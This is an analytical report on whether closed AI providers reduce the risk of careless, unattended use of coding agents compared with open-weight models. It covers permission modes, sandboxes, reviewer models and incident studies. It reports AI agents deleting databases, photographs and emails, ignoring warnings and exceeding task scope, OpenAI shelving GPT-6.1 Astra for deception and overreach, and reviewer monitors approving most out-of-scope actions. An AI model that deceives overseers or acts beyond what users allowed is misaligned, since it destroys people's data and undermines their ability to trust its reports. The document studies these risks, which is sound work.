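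An individual applicant needs a paid plan, stronger login security and a hardware security key, which is a small physical device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants must also pass a government ID check. OpenAI rejects anyone whose verification shows they are under 18. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements or lose their access.

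These checks should deter some criminals and make approved accounts harder to steal, but OpenAI does not expect them to prevent all misuse. Approved customers must still follow the usage policies, and may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

But a user who passes an identity check can still be careless, for example by forgetting to make a backup. OpenAI's guide does not list a sandbox or permission prompts among the requirements. It also explains how to turn Daybreak on for a "headless" request, which a script can start with nobody watching. An approved engineer can therefore presumably leave an agent running overnight with fewer refusals than an ordinary customer, which slightly increases the danger if the engineer is careless.

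The programme's members are probably more careful than average, because security professionals often work in isolated test environments and someone who has given OpenAI a real name has more to lose. This is a useful side effect of choosing customers by profession, but the programme is meant to keep out criminals.

### Models that few or no customers can use

Anthropic has limited the release of its Mythos models, and both Mythos and the more widely available Fable have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. In its September report, Anthropic said it found no malicious cyber activity on either, though it found one case of illicit distillation. The safeguards may explain much of this, but the models were also available for only part of the period the report covers, and fewer people could use Mythos.

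A provider can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic published the statement the same day.

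Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known flaws. While it lasted, the suspension stopped all use of the two models, both careless and careful. Customers could still run Anthropic's other models with the same bypass mode.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

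OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to carelessness. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what someone had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

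The second fault resembles the overreach that led to the loss of Bruno Lemos's database in July, and it is most dangerous when nobody is watching the agent. Deception adds to the danger, because someone who checks the work only in the morning has to rely partly on the agent's own report of what it did overnight.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected Astra to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Customers would therefore have had good reason to let it work unsupervised for longer. By withholding it, OpenAI protected even customers who never read a warning or open a settings page.

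OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July after finding that it overstepped users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. Astra may have been much worse than Sol, or the July deletions may have led OpenAI to raise its standard. Customers can't tell which, so they can't be sure how much overreach OpenAI would now accept in a model it sells. Cancelling Astra also didn't change the models that people were already using.

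#### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause is meant to last until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the broader purpose as ensuring that safety and security keep pace with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) gives a more specific aim, which is to make the models harder for bad actors to misuse.

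Better filters of this type would do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder, since they screen for harmful requests. The pause could increase or reduce accidents, because it keeps careless customers from handing their files to a stronger model, but that model might make fewer mistakes.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work and that its current models remain available. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

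Some of the extra time is for alignment, which means getting a model to do what people want, and the rest is for protecting the model's weights against theft. The alignment work could eventually help careless users, if the next model requires confirmation before it deletes something. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. That wait restrains Anthropic's own researchers and has no direct effect on customers.

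The reasoning behind these decisions pays little attention to careless customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes about defending against AI that is "built carelessly or used maliciously". That phrase leaves out careless use of a well-built model, for example by a software developer who has an ordinary subscription and no backup.

### Whether anyone has lost access for an unsafe setup

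None of the companies' enforcement reports described here documents a ban or restriction imposed solely because a customer ran an agent unsafely. Anthropic doesn't list this among its grounds for bans either. It doesn't break down its 11.4 million bans by cause, so some could have been for this reason, but that seems unlikely because its policies contain no specific rule against it.

The closest case is Google's suspension of OpenClaw users. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026) attributes the suspension to "malicious usage" and a decline in service quality, not to unsafe setups.

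Anthropic has at least some of the information it would need to act against reckless use. It has published the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, so it must collect that setting from many users. But suspending accounts over the setting alone would also punish people who follow Anthropic's advice to use the mode in an isolated environment.

A provider could instead wait to ban customers until they have an accident, but a simple calculation suggests that this would achieve little. Suppose 10,000 careless customers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every week, and nobody becomes more careful after having one. Each ban prevents only that customer's later accidents.

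| What the provider does | Serious accidents in 50 weeks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 |
| Bans customers after an accident, but notices only one accident in ten | About 4,880 |
| Bans customers after every accident | About 3,950 |
| Uses a check that blocks nine in ten accidents from the start | 500 |

Even if the provider detects every accident, bans prevent only about a fifth of them, because most of these customers have at most one in the period. If it detects one in ten, bans prevent about 2%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because people who have just lost their files tend to become more careful without a ban, and those who don't can move to another provider. The threat of suspension might make some customers more careful beforehand, but only if they know about it and expect to have an accident.

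Bans make more sense for repeated harm to other people. If a customer's agent keeps damaging strangers' servers and the customer ignores warnings, the provider has a good reason to end access, whatever the customer intended. By then, the provider also has evidence about this customer and doesn't have to guess from a setting.

### Making access depend on a safe setup

OpenAI already restricts some customers because their accounts are configured unsafely. A Daybreak member who turns off the stronger login security, or has no qualifying hardware key, can lose access to the programme even if they haven't misused anything. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and can reapply after correcting the problem.

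OpenAI could treat agents similarly. It might require Codex to run in a sandbox before a customer can use Daybreak in an unattended session, or before any customer can start a very long run. A customer without a sandbox would lose only those uses and could regain them by changing the setting. This would be much fairer than a ban and would take effect before an accident instead of after one.

A sandbox is harder to verify than a hardware key. When a customer registers a key, OpenAI receives signed information about the key's model, but a report that the sandbox is on would come from software the customer controls. Codex is open source, so someone could alter it to report a sandbox that isn't there, though a customer who is merely careless would be more likely to turn the sandbox on than to fake the report. OpenAI would also have to recognise other safe setups, such as containers.

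## The same agent program with an open-weight model

OpenAI can make access conditional on a safe setup because its customers need its servers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need those servers and can still use the same agent program. Comparing the two models with the same user, task and program shows what closed access adds to what the program already does.

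### Changing only the model

Switching an agent program to an open-weight model can take a single flag. Codex normally uses OpenAI's hosted models, but `codex --oss` starts it with gpt-oss:20b on the user's own machine, according to Ollama (2026), which makes software for running downloaded models. Willison (2025), in *Using Codex CLI with gpt-oss:120b on an NVIDIA DGX Spark via Tailscale*, described running Codex on a laptop and the larger gpt-oss:120b on a separate computer he owned. OpenClaw sets the model in one field of a configuration file, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) compared Claude, GPT and Qwen models by changing only that field.

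Suppose the user from the earlier example opens Codex in the folder `site`, with its default settings, and types "free up some disk space". If the model proposes deleting `site-old`, where the photographs are, Codex asks for approval before running the command, whether the model runs on OpenAI's server or on the laptop. In Full Access, the photographs are deleted in both cases. Isolating the agent program would protect them, but moving only the model to a separate machine, as Willison did, would not, because the commands would still run on the laptop.

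| Control | After the switch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Stay | The agent program produces them |
| Sandbox | Stays | The operating system enforces it |
| Backups | Stay | They don't involve the model |
| Bans and other account enforcement | Vanish | The user has no account with the model's maker |
| Provider monitoring | Vanishes | No request leaves the user's machines |
| Usage limits | Vanish | Only the speed of the hardware limits use |
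| Withdrawal of a model | Vanishes | The maker can't delete the user's copy |
| Reviewer model | Depends on the setup | The user has to supply a model to do the reviewing |
| The model's training | Depends on the model | Makers train differently, and users can retrain the weights |

Switching to an open-weight model affects backups less than any other control. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) used a script, with no model involved, to apply 22 typical mistakes to four database systems, and then tried to undo the damage. The minimum backup setup in each vendor's documentation restored all the protected data that the mistakes had destroyed. A careless user may not have set up backups, but that is equally true with Claude.

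The comparison in the table is less simple when people rent an open-weight model from an outside hosting company, as many do, instead of running it themselves. The host can then require an account, keep logs and impose limits, but the model's maker has no say in those controls.

### Approval modes in open agent programs

Qwen Code, the agent program from the makers of the Qwen models, has the same three approval settings as Gemini CLI, plus two more. According to Qwen Code's *Approval Mode*, from May 2026, it asks the user by default before every file edit and shell command. Plan mode only allows reading, auto-edit mode allows file edits without asking, auto mode uses a reviewer model, and YOLO mode approves everything. The table compares Qwen Code with three other programs that can run open-weight models.

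| Program | Default | How the user removes the prompts | Who reviews in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Works inside a sandbox and asks before leaving it | A flag at the start | A separate Codex agent |
| Qwen Code | Asks before edits and commands | A command, or Shift+Tab until YOLO appears | A model the user has configured |
| Deep Agents Code | Asks before edits, commands and web requests | A flag, then a warning to accept once | A preset model for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI users; otherwise the main model |
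| OpenClaw | Runs commands on the user's machine without asking | Nothing to do | A reviewer, if the user selects this mode |

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says that commands on an ordinary machine start with the loosest settings, with security set to "full", which allows any command, and prompts set to "off". In May, OpenClaw called this setup, which it names YOLO, "the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". Users can switch with one command to a preset named `cautious`, which prompts the user before running any command that isn't on an approved list. The default depends on the machine where the commands run, not on the model, so someone using Claude through OpenClaw starts with as few prompts as someone using a downloaded model.

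The programs also differ in how easily a user can reach the bypass mode, and some open ones are much looser than the closed providers' own. In Claude Code, the user has to request the mode in advance and accept a warning once. In Qwen Code, the user can turn it on mid-session with a few key presses. In Cline, another coding agent, the user only has to tick a box in the settings, with no confirmation. But Deep Agents Code, from the software company LangChain, is stricter than Claude Code in one respect. According to LangChain's *Approval modes*, it ignores the YOLO flag in unattended runs and lets the agent use only shell commands that the user has listed in advance.

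The reviewer model is harder to carry over. Anyone can reuse the published policy of Codex's reviewer, but they need a model to apply it. According to *Auto Mode*, Qwen Code's reviewer runs on whatever fast model the user has configured, or on the main model if there isn't one, so a self-hosted setup uses its own model to review its actions. If the reviewer fails to answer, Qwen Code blocks the action, and after two failures in a row it asks the user. These failures might be frequent on a slow laptop.

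Deep Agents Code puts open-weight users at a more obvious disadvantage. When the main model comes from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, the program picks a separate model from the same company as the reviewer. With other providers, the main model reviews its own proposals unless the user chooses another reviewer. A model that has mistaken `site-old` for leftover build files may well repeat the mistake as reviewer. A separate reviewer can also make mistakes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively, mostly where the user had never stated the limit.

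### How much the model itself matters

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They wrote 500 harmless tasks in which an agent could easily go too far, and ran the same models on them inside different agent programs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder that contains some junk and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something outside the task. Sonnet 4.6 is a closed model, and the other two are Chinese open-weight models.

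| Program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6, the closed model, had the highest rate in Claude Code, and GLM-4.6 had the highest rate in every other program. Switching programs changed Sonnet 4.6's rate by up to 26.6 percentage points, while switching models within one program changed the rate by at most 15.9 points. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, had the lowest rate with every model. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring had flagged turned out to be fine. These false positives seem unlikely to explain the large gap between Claude Code and OpenHands.

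Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran five current models through them with the same agent program. For the Replit deletion, they built a project whose tests wipe a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its own work destroys the live data. In a control version, the tests use a temporary database, and running them harms nothing.

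In the rebuilt incidents with no attacker, the four closed models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of sessions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the open-weight model, caused it in 29%. Each model had only three attempts per incident, so small differences between them mean little. Differences between the incidents, such as whether the tests the agent ran shared a database with the live site, explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained 2%.

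DeepSeek-V4-Flash did look worse at heeding warnings. Wang and colleagues took the harmful sessions and replayed the step that caused the harm with small changes, such as adding a warning about the danger. DeepSeek repeated the step despite a warning in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions. GPT-5.6 Luna never did this and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 2 of 34, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model, did it in 15 of 49. A program that relies on warning the model would therefore protect users of some models less, and those include both open and closed models.

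Open-weight models vary widely, so one can't represent the rest. Kaya and colleagues also gave database tasks to six open-weight models small enough to run locally. With no safeguards added, protected data was permanently lost in 3.0% of trials with the best model and 16.8% with the worst.

Local hardware may add another risk. A small machine can hold less of the conversation at once, so the agent program has to condense it sooner, and instructions can be lost. Wang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw assistant that was told to suggest deletions but not make them. It lost that instruction when it condensed its conversation, then deleted more than 200 emails. Ollama recommends room for at least 32,000 tokens when running Codex, but a long session can easily fill that.

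### Whether the users behave differently

These tests compare models, but the user chooses the settings that make a run reckless. A good study would take people who use the same agent program for similar work and compare how often users of closed models and users of open-weight models run it without review or isolation. Nobody appears to have published one.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, records how much people use each model. According to *State of AI* (2026), open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic by late 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) puts their share at 48.4% of tokens in the week of 13 April 2026. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) separates use by agents from other use and finds that agents accounted for most tokens by that summer. So plenty of people probably run agents on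 open-weight models, but token counts don't show whether they approve every command or leave the agents unattended.

Studies of OpenClaw users give more direct evidence of behaviour, but they don't separate users by model. *AgentWorm* (2026) includes a survey of 104 public OpenClaw configurations. None of the 36 that were backups of real setups had the sandbox turned on or restricted which commands the agent could run, although 29 had a login configured for the program's gateway. People who post their settings online may be unusual, and a sample of 36 can't rule out that nearly one user in ten turns these controls on. Still, the survey suggests that most OpenClaw users keep the loose defaults, whichever model they connect.

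*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) draws on what OpenClaw users write about the access they give their agents. One user kept local models for internal work, and another rented a server so the agent couldn't reach their own files. These posts show that some people think about isolation and that privacy is one reason to choose a local model, but they don't show whether users of local models are more careful than users of closed ones.

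People who run local models could plausibly be either more or less careful than users of closed models. Setting up a local model takes some technical skill, and people with that skill may be more likely to know what a container is. But they may also be more confident, and Anthropic's data showed that experienced Claude Code users skipped the prompts more often than beginners did. Someone who chose a local model to escape a company's restrictions might also be less patient with prompts.

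The developers of a program that accepts both kinds of model could help answer this question by reporting the share of sessions run in bypass mode with each. They would also need to know whether each session ran on a disposable machine. People who use local models for privacy are probably more likely than others to turn off usage reporting, so the figures would tend to miss the group in question.

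### Why counting incidents misleads

The best-known accidents, including those at Replit and PocketOS and the Codex deletions of July 2026, all involved closed models. If most agents run on closed models, most accidents will involve them even when open models are equally risky, so these cases alone don't show that closed models are more dangerous or that closed access doesn't help.

The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of use, so it depends heavily on how we measure use. Suppose, for illustration, that 85 of 100 reported accidents involved closed models and 15 involved open-weight ones. The first two rows below use OpenRouter's shares for the April week. The last row is a guess that allows for the many people who use Claude Code or Codex through a subscription and so don't appear in OpenRouter's data.

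| Measure of use | Closed share | Open-weight share | What the same 100 accidents imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 51.6% | 48.4% | Closed models have 5.3 times the accident rate |
| Spending on OpenRouter | 84.7% | 15.3% | The rates are about equal |
| A guess that includes subscriptions | 95% | 5% | Open-weight models have 3.4 times the accident rate |

The ideal denominator would be the number of consequential actions that agents took with neither review nor isolation, but no company publishes that number. None of the measures above matches it. OpenRouter's shares, for instance, cover all use, including chat.

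The counts are also unreliable. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent failures and attacks, and warned against using them to rank vendors. Companies that disclose more look worse, and successful controls rarely make the news. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 came from a single website. Wang and colleagues, who built their own catalogue, add that few reports name the model and its version, so even with a perfect denominator, an analyst often couldn't sort the accidents by open and closed models.

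Reporting probably also differs between the two groups. If a Claude or GPT agent deletes a database, the user can complain publicly to a famous company, and journalists will take an interest. Someone whose downloaded model wipes a home directory has no provider to blame and may restore the backup or not mention it. This would make open-weight accidents look rarer than they are, but nobody knows by how much.

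### The case that closed access is more cautious

The strongest argument for closed providers is their reach. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, that one decision added a reviewer model to most new Claude Code sessions. Nobody can do that for users of open-weight models, because they are spread across many programs, and a better default in Qwen Code doesn't help someone who uses OpenClaw.

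Closed providers can also correct a model for all their customers at once, as OpenAI did with further training after the July deletions. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but people who downloaded the old one keep it until they replace it. Newer models do seem to cause less harm. Wang and colleagues tested six models on 63 of their rebuilt incidents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

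But models don't automatically improve, as GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach showed. Someone who has tested a downloaded model and knows its weaknesses at least doesn't have to worry that it will change.

The power to withdraw a model after release belongs most clearly to closed providers. The maker of an open-weight model can refuse to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but can't recall the copies if people later discover that the model deletes databases. A closed provider can keep testing a model after release and still withdraw it. Testing is cheap for both, since running all the rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

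The argument from defaults is weaker than it first looks, because defaults come with the agent program, not the weights. A person who runs gpt-oss in Codex gets the sandbox OpenAI designed. Closed providers still have a practical advantage because they supply the model and the program together, so most of their customers never have to choose a program. Customers who choose a different program keep the closed model but lose the protection of the provider's defaults.

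### The case that it is not

Agent programs offer the same bypass mode under different names. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) lists those names for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and Cursor, and reports that the mode appeared first in Cursor and then in Claude Code. Docker sells isolated environments for agents, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but the list is easy to check. If closed access made companies more cautious about careless use, we might expect their bypass modes to be harder to turn on than everyone else's. Claude Code's is somewhat harder to turn on than Qwen Code's or Cline's, but each takes only one deliberate choice.

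Users may also trust stronger models more. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three to six months on the hardest agent tests in mid-2026. People soon stop leaving a weak model unattended because it doesn't finish the job. The small models that Kaya and colleagues tested completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on three of the database systems. Users are more likely to give live credentials to a model that nearly always succeeds and let it run overnight, and a mistake then does more damage.

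Greater capability didn't clearly reduce the mistakes, either. In the rebuilt incidents without an attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 24% of sessions and Luna, a less capable model from the same family, did so in 20%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if capability did help, closed models wouldn't keep much of an advantage, because open-weight models are only a few months behind. The open-weight models of late 2026 are roughly as capable as the closed models that people were already leaving unattended that summer.

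The providers' marketing is harder to reconcile with caution. Anthropic wrote in the announcement of its new default that auto mode makes models such as Opus 5 "more practical to leave running for hours". A Qwen Code newsletter said that everyone now wants agents to finish "without babysitting", pointed to the `/goal` command in Claude Code and then in Codex, and introduced Qwen Code's own version. On this evidence, the closed providers promoted unattended work first and the open programs followed. Closed providers also earn more when an agent runs all night on a paid API, whereas the maker of a free download earns nothing from such a run.

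Anthropic promoted long runs together with a reviewer model, and Qwen Code copied that idea too. Encouraging people to leave an agent alone is much less reckless when something competent checks its commands. It becomes a problem when it reaches people whose setup has no such check. If the user with the photographs moved from Claude Code in auto mode to OpenClaw and kept OpenClaw's defaults, nothing would review the deletion of `site-old` before it ran, whether they used a downloaded model or Claude.
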